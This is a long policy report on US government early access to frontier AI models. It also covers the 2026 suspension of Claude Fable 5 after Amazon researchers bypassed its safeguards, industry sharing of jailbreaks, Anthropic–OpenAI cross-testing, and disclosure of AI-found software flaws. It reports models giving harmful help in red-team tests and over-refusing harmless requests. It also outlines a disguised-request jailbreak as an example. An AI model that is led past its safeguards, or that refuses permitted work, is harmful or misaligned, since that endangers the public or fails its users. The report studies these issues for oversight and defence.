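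By late August the NSA had taken a key role in the programme. Its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the participating companies, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). That would go well beyond Section 3, which covers only models that meet the cyber threshold.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted its Astra model for review under the framework and called the process "productive". Companies don't have to say whether they participated, as CBS News noted, and neither they nor the government has to release results. Other developers may have submitted models without saying so publicly, or may have declined.

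The White House had still not published the framework in the second week of September. According to tportal, an official had earlier told Axios that the government would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified. The criteria for covered models and the testing method would go only to developers and researchers who needed them.

The government has good reason to keep the benchmark secret. Developers who knew the tests could train a model to do badly on them, and foreign governments could learn which kinds of attack worry US officials most. But these reasons don't apply to the framework's rules on who may see a model, how long officials may keep what they learn and whether they may use it against the company, because those rules would hardly help a hacker. The official's remark also suggests that at least part of the document is unclassified.

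Secrecy about those rules could also reduce participation. Semafor noted that companies left out of the briefing would find it hard to decide whether to join. A small developer would have to hand over its most valuable product on terms it had not read, or first ask the government to explain them privately. OpenAI, by contrast, has lawyers and staff who regularly talk to officials.

Lawmakers criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc", according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). The complaint is reasonable, because Congress can't easily judge whether 30 days is enough, or whether officials treat competing companies alike, without knowing the terms. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House asking it to publish them. By early September the secrecy had also led to a lawsuit against federal agencies.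 *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported the suit, along with criticism of the framework by the group Protect Democracy. The allegation was that the framework could hide corruption or manipulation of AI systems. No public evidence shows that it has, but outsiders would struggle to detect either under the current arrangement.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) argued more broadly that people should not accept high-stakes AI outputs purely because they trust institutions. The White House could address much of this criticism by publishing the framework's terms and the number of models reviewed, while keeping the tests classified.

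### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration forced a frontier model off the market without using the new scheme. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June in two versions, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work.

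At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to stop any foreign national from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The ban included the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

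The Commerce Department issued the directive under export control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. A US official confirmed the legal basis, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Giving a foreign national inside the country access to controlled technology can also count as an export, which is why the ban applied to Anthropic's staff. National Law Review described the directive as the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model.

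The information behind the directive came from another developer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally alerted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026). Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and one of its cloud providers, and it also sells competing AI models. Its warning may have been sincere, but an official would have had good reason to get the finding checked independently.

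Anthropic's checks suggested that the finding was minor. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it tested, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but other researchers can repeat the comparison if they have Amazon's report.

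Officials still had a serious reason to worry. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the hacking abilities of Mythos 5. A method that broadly defeated them would have made those abilities available to anyone, and it takes time to determine whether a jailbreak is broad or narrow. It is harder to defend how little the government told Anthropic, which had to fix the problem. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials initially described the evidence only verbally. On the day of the directive, Anthropic could say only which report it believed the directive was based on.

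Accounts also differ on what happened before the launch. An unnamed official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to delay the release, according to *Suspending Fable 5 access*, a repost of press coverage. The newsletter AI Central's *Investor and Informant* reports that Anthropic gave the government notice several times and met no objection. Neither source is strong enough to settle the matter. One agency may have asked for a delay while another raised no concerns.

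The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had confirmed the change. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, government testers at CAISI examined both the new safeguards and the old ones, whose failure had prompted the suspension, and agreed that both were extremely strong.

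### How voluntary is it?

The suspension did not break the promise in Section 3, which only stops officials from using that section to create a licensing requirement. Another part of the order preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including export controls. The Commerce Department can therefore restrict a model the week after release even if its developer declined to take part in early access.

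The Commerce Department lifted its licensing requirement for Anthropic's models on conditions that resemble a compulsory version of the scheme. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that, in its letter of 30 June, the department relied on Anthropic's commitments to detect and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. The department reserved the right to restore the requirement if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments.

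In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic also promised to:

- give government partners earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with the safeguards for those models;
- assign its own technical staff to work with the testers;
- notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- share its reports on threats before publishing them;
- take part in the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws, now called Gold Eagle.

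Anthropic's promises go beyond what Section 3 asks of anyone. They cover misuse after release as well as testing before it, and would give officials information that they could not get by examining a model for a month. Some of the promises continued or expanded earlier work with the government. But Anthropic made them public on the day the controls ended, so it is hard to treat them as voluntary.

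Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that OpenAI had also been asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Such a request carries more weight when a competitor has just lost its main product for more than two weeks.

Still, the evidence doesn't show that the government punishes companies for staying out of the framework. The directive followed a specific technical finding and came before officials had finished designing the framework. Cooperation also didn't protect Anthropic, which had worked with US government testers on Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. A developer could reasonably conclude that early access is worth offering because it builds relationships with officials, but that it doesn't protect against a sudden order.

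Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set in law and based on technical facts. Such a process would be formally less voluntary but more predictable, because companies would know what evidence could stop a release and how to answer it. Industry executives and policymakers quoted in Jacobs's *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* expected matters to settle once the executive order was fully in place, but the framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether they have.

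A shared measure of severity would also help. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners after the suspension. It scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on added capability, since weaker models could do the same work. An official with such a score could still have ordered both models offline worldwide, but would have had to explain why a low-scoring finding justified the order.

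The pressure had at least one useful result, which is that Anthropic opened a channel where anyone can report jailbreaks of Fable 5 that involve hacking, without signing a confidentiality agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, contrast this channel with the company's programme for chemical, biological and nuclear jailbreaks, which bars participants from disclosing findings without consent. They attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk. That is an inference about Anthropic's motives, though the timing fits it.

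### Who receives the information now?

Section 3 offers "the Federal Government" access to a model but doesn't name the agency that would hold it. In the summer of 2026, information about frontier models went to several agencies. Developers had agreements with CAISI, the NSA judged which models were covered, and Amazon's warning went to the Treasury, after which the Commerce Department acted on it.

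On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure and civil society groups. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) found no sign of CISA in the project. A single coordinator could prevent some of the confusion of June, when a company had to work out for itself what the government thought was wrong. But CISA helped to design the early-access framework, and the order tasks it with helping hospitals, banks and utilities get defensive tools. If developers' warnings go to a body that does not include CISA, someone will have to pass the warnings on before those organisations can use them.

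The companies have also promised to share information with people outside government. On 29 September six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord with the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). An auditor who works inside a company for months could learn things that government testers would miss in 30 days, but this will help officials only if the auditor is free to tell them.

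## How do developers share with one another, and what reaches governments?

A company that finds a jailbreak has information its competitors may need, but it also has commercial reasons not to share it. In March 2025 the six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share this kind of information with one another, but no government is a party to the agreement.

### What the companies agreed

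The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) spent about a year working with the companies' experts and lawyers to settle the scope and legal protections of its information-sharing agreement, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. During that year it also shared information more simply, by briefing members on the main lessons from jailbreaks Anthropic had published and from OpenAI's threat reports, and by helping to notify researchers at the other companies.

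The agreement covers model vulnerabilities, threats to models and capabilities of concern. Its purpose is to manage serious risks to national security and public safety, so it would not cover a chatbot's political bias.

Companies that receive information may use it only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security. The Frontier Model Forum kept the scope narrow, arguing that this makes the information more useful to recipients.

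The FMF also built legal and technical systems to keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. Competitors who meet to swap information can end up coordinating their prices or product plans, which competition law forbids. The list of permitted uses probably helps the FMF comply, because it gives the exchange a purpose other than business. But the FMF has not explained how the systems work, so outsiders don't know whether its staff read what members send, whether recipients learn who sent it, or how long recipients may keep it.

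### One jailbreak, from finder to recipient

Suppose testers at one member company find that their model will explain how to make a nerve agent if the request looks like a chemistry exam. This is a model vulnerability, and if the explanation is good enough to help an attacker, it also reveals a capability of concern.

The company first decides whether to share the jailbreak. The FMF has published no deadline for sharing and no severity level above which members are expected to share. If the company shares the jailbreak, the other five members may receive the prompts themselves as well as a description. The FMF says the exchange brings together the teams that build technical defences, so the prompts should reach safety engineers.

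The table applies the nine permitted uses to this invented case.

| Permitted use | What a recipient could do with the jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Build a profile of attackers who use the technique |
| Safe development of models | Generate training examples that teach its own model to refuse the disguised request |
| Incident response | Plan in advance what to do if someone uses the technique successfully |
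| Model evaluations | Add the technique to its standard red-team tests |
| Safeguards | Retrain a classifier to recognise the disguise |
| Safety research | Study why models fall for it |
| Safety guidance | Change its internal rules on chemistry questions |
| Monitoring and detection | Watch for customers who are trying it |
| Vulnerability assessments | Check whether its own systems have the same weakness, and fix them |

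A recipient could not use the jailbreak in an advertisement to show that the sender's model is unsafe, or use anything it learned about the sender's model to make its own more capable. The second limit is hard to police because a model that refuses dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones is both safer and a better product, and an engineer who has learned how a competitor's filter works can't forget it when moving to another project. The FMF has not said how it checks that members respect the limits, or what happens to those that don't.

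Its public statements also don't mention any duty to fix the problem or to tell the sender whether the jailbreak worked on other companies' models. Such replies would be valuable because a technique that works on all six companies' models points to a weakness in how the industry trains its models, while one that works on only one model is probably due to a mistake by that model's developer.

The finder of a jailbreak can report it to CAISI at any time. It is less clear whether a recipient can, because none of the nine uses plainly covers passing the information to a government. A recipient that reproduced the jailbreak on its own model would have its own finding, which it could perhaps report without revealing where the idea came from.

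The company that finds a vulnerability may also be a competitor of the model's developer. In June 2026, Amazon's researchers got around the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Both companies had already signed the agreement, which covers this kind of finding. Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the matter to the Treasury Secretary. It is unclear from public accounts whether Amazon also used the FMF's channel, and the agreement is voluntary, so it could not have required Amazon to do so.

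### The first year

The Frontier Model Forum's progress update of 16 February 2026, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use prompts" in biology and cybersecurity. A dual-use prompt, such as a question about how a virus spreads, could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker.

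Shared guidance of this sort could do more good than many individual warnings. If six companies each decide which questions are too dangerous to answer, an attacker can go to the most permissive one. A common standard would make that harder if the companies follow it.

In May the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) called the first year's results promising and said that sharing had led to concrete improvements in safety and security across its members, but it did not describe any of those improvements in detail. Its page *FMF Information Sharing* lists three public statements about the agreement. None includes the agreement's text, the number of items shared or an assessment by anyone outside the FMF.

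The claims are plausible, since the companies face similar attacks and benefit from each other's warnings. But the FMF's description doesn't show how often members used the exchange or how evenly the six companies contributed. OpenAI's account of its work with UK AISI is also self-reported, but it gave the number of vulnerability reports and described the changes that followed.

Jailbreaks need to stay secret, but secrecy is harder to justify for summary statistics. The FMF could publish the number of items in each category, the usual delay between discovery and sharing, and the proportion that led to a fix. None of these figures would help an attacker, and an independent auditor could check them without publishing the underlying material.

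The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has been more open about its methods, publishing a framework on jailbreaks and inviting outside experts to comment on it until 21 December 2026. Their comments can improve how companies think about jailbreaks, but the experts still can't see how well the exchange works.

### Sharing information about copied models

In April 2026 the press reported that members were using the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) to counter adversarial distillation, a use with obvious commercial value. Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", so that the student acquires much of the teacher's ability at a much lower cost. The FMF's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that developers often do this legitimately, for example to make smaller versions of their own models. Adversarial distillation copies a competitor's model without permission,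 often by sending it huge numbers of questions in breach of its terms of service.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) to detect attempts to copy their models. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, a fuller version of the story, reported that OpenAI confirmed it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the FMF declined to comment.

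The companies have not said exactly what they exchange, but sharing information would help them detect someone who spreads millions of questions over thousands of accounts. To each company, that person may look like a crowd of ordinary customers. The operation is easier to recognise if the same payment details or patterns of questions turn up at three companies. Cybersecurity firms regularly share data on attackers for this reason.

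Whether the agreement covers distillation is less clear. The category of threats includes unauthorised access to a model, but the person copying it may be a paying customer who is breaking the terms of service. The agreement also lets recipients use what they learn only for safety and security. The exchange therefore fits the agreement only if copying a model is a security problem and not just a loss of business.

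The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) made the case for this in February, six weeks before the press reports. It points out that a student model can acquire the teacher's dangerous capabilities without the teacher's safeguards. Chris Meserole, the FMF's executive director, went further in testimony to a House subcommittee on 4 June (Meserole 2026, in *The AI Security Landscape*). He argued that foreign states could use distilled models to attack the United States, and that once someone releases such a model openly, criminals can use it without worrying about safeguards. He added that efforts to secure critical infrastructure would fail unless the country also dealt with distillation.

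Others who discuss the exchange as a security matter focus on theft. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, welcomed the exchange in *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) as a strong first step against Chinese industrial espionage.

The companies also have a commercial motive. Bloomberg reported that imitation models could undercut the American companies on price and take their customers, and that US officials estimated the lost profit at billions of dollars a year. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* described the effort as protecting the companies' "commercial edge". An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai referred to the "so-called" risk of adversarial distillation and presented the exchange as an attempt to curb Chinese competitors.

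A related dispute concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that companies with closed models benefit when regulators scrutinize open ones more closely, and that critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, have warned that safety rules could entrench the largest firms.

The exchange probably serves both safety and commerce, with the balance depending on which capabilities the copiers want. It has a clear safety benefit when it stops someone from extracting a model's hacking skills, but it mainly protects revenue when the target is the model's ability to write marketing emails. The FMF could disclose which kind of case is more common without naming suspects, but it has not.

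The exchange is also weak evidence that companies will share information in harder cases. All three lose money when someone copies their models, so each gains by warning the others. A company that finds an embarrassing flaw in its own product has much less to gain from telling a competitor.

Meserole's testimony suggests that the law is unsettled too. He asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under competition and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. That is understandable because competition authorities look closely at agreements among large companies to act against cheaper competitors.

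### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, two members, OpenAI and Anthropic, shared information much more publicly. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's models under a separate agreement, and both published the results on 27 August.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes tests that Anthropic and OpenAI ran on each other's models in June and early July. Each company used the other's publicly available models through the interface that outside programmers use. Each also relaxed some of the external filters on its own models so that the filters would not interrupt the tests. The companies exchanged results before publication to reduce the chance of serious misunderstandings.

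Anthropic studied OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. In its most labour-intensive test, a Claude agent played the user in thousands of long conversations and tried to draw out harmful behaviour. Another copy of Claude scored the conversations, and staff reviewed some of them by hand. When their instructions encouraged misuse, the general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, helped with it more readily than Anthropic expected. They gave detailed help with buying nuclear materials on hidden websites and planning terrorist attacks, often after a simple direct request. The reasoning model o3 matched or outperformed Anthropic's own models on most tests, though it refused more often.

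OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and reported that they were good at following their developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, which avoided many false answers but made them less useful.

Both companies warned against treating the results as a ranking. Each knew its own models better, and the scenarios were deliberately extreme. Anthropic could not use tests that needed the OpenAI models' private reasoning. It also relied on Claude to score conversations involving Claude, although it usually hid the models' identities.

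The exercise still gave each company useful findings. OpenAI said Anthropic's findings mostly matched problems it was already working on, but some of the unusual scenarios were new to it. It also said common testing tools would make future exercises easier, and that CAISI and UK AISI were well placed to help with this.

Publication let governments and independent researchers read the methods and examine the findings, which the FMF's exchange does not. But it came at least seven weeks after the tests ended, and the models had been in public use throughout. The arrangement would not have warned officials about a dangerous model before its release.

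After the two companies' joint safety study, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access to Claude, alleging that it had broken the terms of service by using Claude to improve competing products. According to Dataconomy's *OpenAI and Anthropic team up for joint AI safety study* (2025), OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the cutoff was unrelated to the study. Even so, access given for safety testing could also help a competitor's product team, so such agreements need to limit how the access is used.

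OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing a second round of cross-testing in 2026. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described a proposed legally binding agreement under which each company would test the other's commercial models and keep none of the data. The agreement would exclude unreleased models, according to AzerNEWS' *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic*. Both accounts rely on a report by The Information, and it is unclear whether the companies completed the deal. The terms would protect trade secrets, but testing would still start only after release, which was the main weakness of the 2025 exercise.

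### Developers outside the FMF

The FMF's agreement excludes non-member developers such as xAI, which has an agreement with CAISI. If a member finds a jailbreak that also works on xAI's models, xAI will not get a warning through the FMF's channel, and CAISI may not be free to pass one on.

In February the FMF said it intended to try voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. By May it was still working on this and had not named any company that had joined. Each new participant increases the risk that a jailbreak will leak. Including Chinese developers would be particularly difficult. Some of their models are close enough to the frontier for their flaws to matter, but American companies would be reluctant to share attack methods with firms they accuse of copying them.

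Open-weight developers would also gain less from a warning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that a company cannot update the safeguards on a model once it has released the weights. The company could still fix the next version and warn organisations that run the current one.

Some organizations outside the FMF have formed their own group. Engadget's *NVIDIA launches 'Open Secure AI Alliance' initiative to improve cyber defense* reports that Nvidia gathered 27 founding members, including SpaceX, Dell and the Linux Foundation, to repair and disclose vulnerabilities using open technology. Microsoft belongs to both groups, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta did not join the new one. The two groups do different work, but the split could leave makers of open and closed models learning about attacks separately. Microsoft can't easily share what it learns in the FMF with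 the new group, because the FMF's permitted uses don't clearly allow it.

Three FMF members, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are working on a standards body, which OpenAI confirmed on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the model is FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* adds that the companies plan to proceed without government oversight and hope to launch by early 2027. A body with powers like FINRA's could demand records from its members and check their claims, which the FMF has not reported doing. But without government oversight, officials would again depend on the industry to tell them what it found.

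### What governments receive

The FMF was founded in July 2023 with a mandate to build channels among companies, governments and others. Nearly three years later, it had a working exchange among companies but only plans for one with governments.

| Route to government | Status in mid-2026 | What officials receive |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer's own bilateral channel, such as its agreement with CAISI | Operating | Models to test, and whatever findings the developer chooses to share |
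| The FMF's publications, workshops and testimony | Operating | General guidance and trends, mostly available to the public too |
| Information from the FMF's private exchange | The FMF is exploring it | No announced arrangement |
| Common practices to connect sharing with incident reporting | Planned | Nothing yet |

The plans are cautiously worded. In February the FMF said it would set up further channels with governments and others "as needed", and in May it spoke of exploring "appropriate" sharing with government partners. Meserole told Congress in June that officials should strengthen existing channels rather than build entirely new ones, because trust takes time to develop. He also asked the government to explain when it might have to disclose information that companies share voluntarily.

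A good argument for keeping governments out at first is that engineers will probably speak more freely about their failures if no regulator is listening, which a young exchange needs. But officials then miss findings that bilateral channels can't easily provide. Each developer can tell CAISI about its own models, while the FMF's members can discover together that one technique works against all their models. A government preparing for attacks would need to know about such an industry-wide weakness. The FMF could report it without naming the companies or including the prompts.

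Meserole testified that the hacking abilities of models like Claude Mythos Preview should not have surprised anyone, because they followed a trend that had been visible for nearly two years. In 2024 an AI agent found and repaired a flaw in the database software SQLite. In 2025 researchers at Berkeley used the leading models of the time to find 15 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, and a Google agent found about 20. Yet he acknowledged that policymakers knew relatively little about the trend.

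All of that evidence was public, so secrecy alone can't explain the surprise. Officials also needed someone to tell them what the results meant for the systems they protect, and how soon it would matter. The companies were in the best position to do this, and they had already agreed to share information about "capabilities of concern" with each other.

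## Where do the software flaws that AI models find get sent?

Most of the software vulnerabilities that AI models find are reported to the people who maintain the software, and governments hear about only some of them. This follows a custom, much older than frontier AI, of privately telling the people who can fix a flaw. The custom works best when only a few flaws are found at a time. In 2026, models began finding thousands of them, and the US government launched a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, to sort the reports and speed up repairs.

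### How one flaw gets repaired

Security researchers call the custom coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A simple case has four steps:

1. The finder privately sends the maintainer enough detail to reproduce the flaw.
2. The maintainer confirms the flaw and writes a repair, called a patch.
3. An authorised organisation gives the flaw a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that lets everyone refer to the same flaw by the same name.
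4. The finder publishes the technical details, ideally after users have had time to install the patch.

Finders usually set a deadline, because a maintainer without one could leave users exposed indefinitely. According to Anthropic, the convention is to publish 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after the patch if that comes sooner.

Some cases need a coordinator, for instance when the maintainer does not reply or when several companies' products contain the same flaw. In the United States, CISA does this work. Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026) describes CISA's procedure. An analyst checks that the flaw is new, opens a case, puts the finder in touch with the company and asks the company to validate the claim. Analysts prefer to do this through a secure platform, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE). Carnegie Mellon University's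 Software Engineering Institute hosts VINCE and CISA sponsors it, according to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*. Under CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, the finder, the company and CISA aim to publish at the same time, so that users get clear instructions as soon as attackers can read about the flaw.

A patch protects only those who install it, and some organisations don't know they need it. In 2021 attackers exploited Log4J, an open-source logging tool. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that many commercial products rely on open-source code without documenting it, and that CISA and private companies needed months to find and fix the affected software.

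### Thousands of flaws at once

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, gave organisations that build or maintain important software a chance to fix their code before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join the original 50 or so. The new organisations came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

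When a partner scans its own code, it can fix the flaws it finds without first telling anyone outside the organisation. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser this way. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its main systems, including 400 of high or critical severity.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects that belong to other people, and it does need to disclose the flaws it found in them. The company hired six outside security firms to reproduce the model's findings, judge their severity and write reports for the maintainers. It sends other findings without this check, sometimes because the maintainers have asked for the raw results.

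*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) relayed Anthropic's first public totals to a security mailing list in May. Anthropic (2026) updated the totals on 2 November. The table compares the two counts for open-source software flaws of every severity.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Anthropic's models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
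| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reports sent without an outside firm's check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the backlog also grew. Between the two dates, the number of reported flaws rose by about 3,500 and the number of patches by 532, so maintainers were told of more than six new flaws for each one they repaired.

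Many repairs have also taken longer than the conventional 90 days. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, more than 900 flaws from that period would still have had no known fix in November. The true number may be somewhat lower, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. According to *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic has also stopped counting some reports because many duplicated its other findings.

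By November, the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed that 94% were real. That figure includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker could not normally reach the faulty code.

The severity of the flaws is more doubtful. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares the ratings that Anthropic had published by September. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. In Anthropic's figures from May, reviewers also confirmed the high or critical rating for only 62% of the flaws they checked. Exaggerated ratings make it harder for maintainers to decide what to fix first.

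Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, while its detailed ledger marked only 202 as fixed. He works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but anyone could compare the two figures. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, had objected earlier that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Once Anthropic reveals the details, outsiders can check individual findings against the hashes it published, but the hashes can't confirm its totals.

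### Why repairs are slow

Companies have repaired their own code much faster than volunteers have repaired open-source software. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a scanning tool for business customers, its users patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities using a weaker model than Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the fact that companies can assign their own engineers to fix their code, whereas open-source fixes usually have to wait for a volunteer.

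Those volunteers were already dealing with a flood of poor reports. People use AI tools to generate plausible descriptions of flaws that don't exist, sometimes hoping for a reward, and a maintainer may spend hours proving there is nothing to fix. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) found that mass discovery by AI was a much bigger problem for open-source projects than for large companies such as Microsoft. Good reports take time to handle too. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were short of capacity, and some asked it to send its reports more slowly.

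Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* describes how the company tries to limit the burden on maintainers. It labels reports that come from AI, includes a suggested patch where it can, and tries to agree on a manageable pace before sending a project many findings. If a maintainer does not respond within 15 days, Anthropic aims to pass the flaw to an outside coordinator.

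The same policy shortens the deadlines for flaws reported from 1 January 2027. Anthropic aims to share details of high-severity or critical flaws after 30 days and of other flaws after 45 days, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days.

The case for shorter deadlines is that once many people have capable models, someone else may find the same flaw, so secrecy protects users for less time. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which shows that others sometimes find flaws first. But shorter deadlines may seem harsh when so many maintainers have missed the longer one, and they don't add volunteers to make repairs. Unless repairs get faster, the new policy could lead Anthropic to publish more unpatched flaws.

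American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* reported in May that AI tools were flooding the CVE catalogue with new flaws and sharply reducing the quality of its data. Banks use the catalogue for defence and to meet regulatory requirements, so bad entries could lead them to fix the wrong flaws.

### What Gold Eagle is meant to do

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 required the Treasury Secretary to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities within 30 days, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The Treasury was to consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA, and to work with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure that chose to take part. The White House announced Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline.

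The White House (2026) said in a release that Gold Eagle had already begun to take in and rank vulnerabilities. Officials gave more detail on a press call, covered in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, and CISA published a fact sheet a month later. Together these accounts describe five tasks.

| Task | What officials have described |
|---|---|
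| Intake | Organisations submit flaws through a platform that the Software Engineering Institute helped to build |
| Validation | Gold Eagle checks that a reported flaw is real and removes duplicate reports |
| Coordinated scanning | Participants avoid wasting effort by searching the same software for the same flaws |
| Ranking | Engineers from government and industry decide which flaws need attention first and help to fix them |
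| Distribution | Defenders in government and business receive patches and advice in order of priority |

Suppose a bank scans an open-source library it depends on and finds a serious flaw. It could report the flaw to Gold Eagle, which would check the report and compare it with others. If the flaw qualified for coordinated disclosure, CISA would open a case in VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). The library's maintainers would then get one validated report instead of perhaps ten unchecked ones. Once they had a patch, Gold Eagle could tell hospitals and power companies that use the same library to install it.

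The distribution stage was the least developed at launch. A senior official said in July that administrators were still creating a system to share flaws with those affected without letting the details leak.

The Treasury houses and manages Gold Eagle, with support from CISA and the Defense Department. In its release, the government also mentioned open-source partners and infrastructure companies as participants but named none. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director at the time of the launch, said developers of open-source AI models were included, again without naming them, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Officials said they would use Mythos to look for flaws, and Anthropic has promised to participate.

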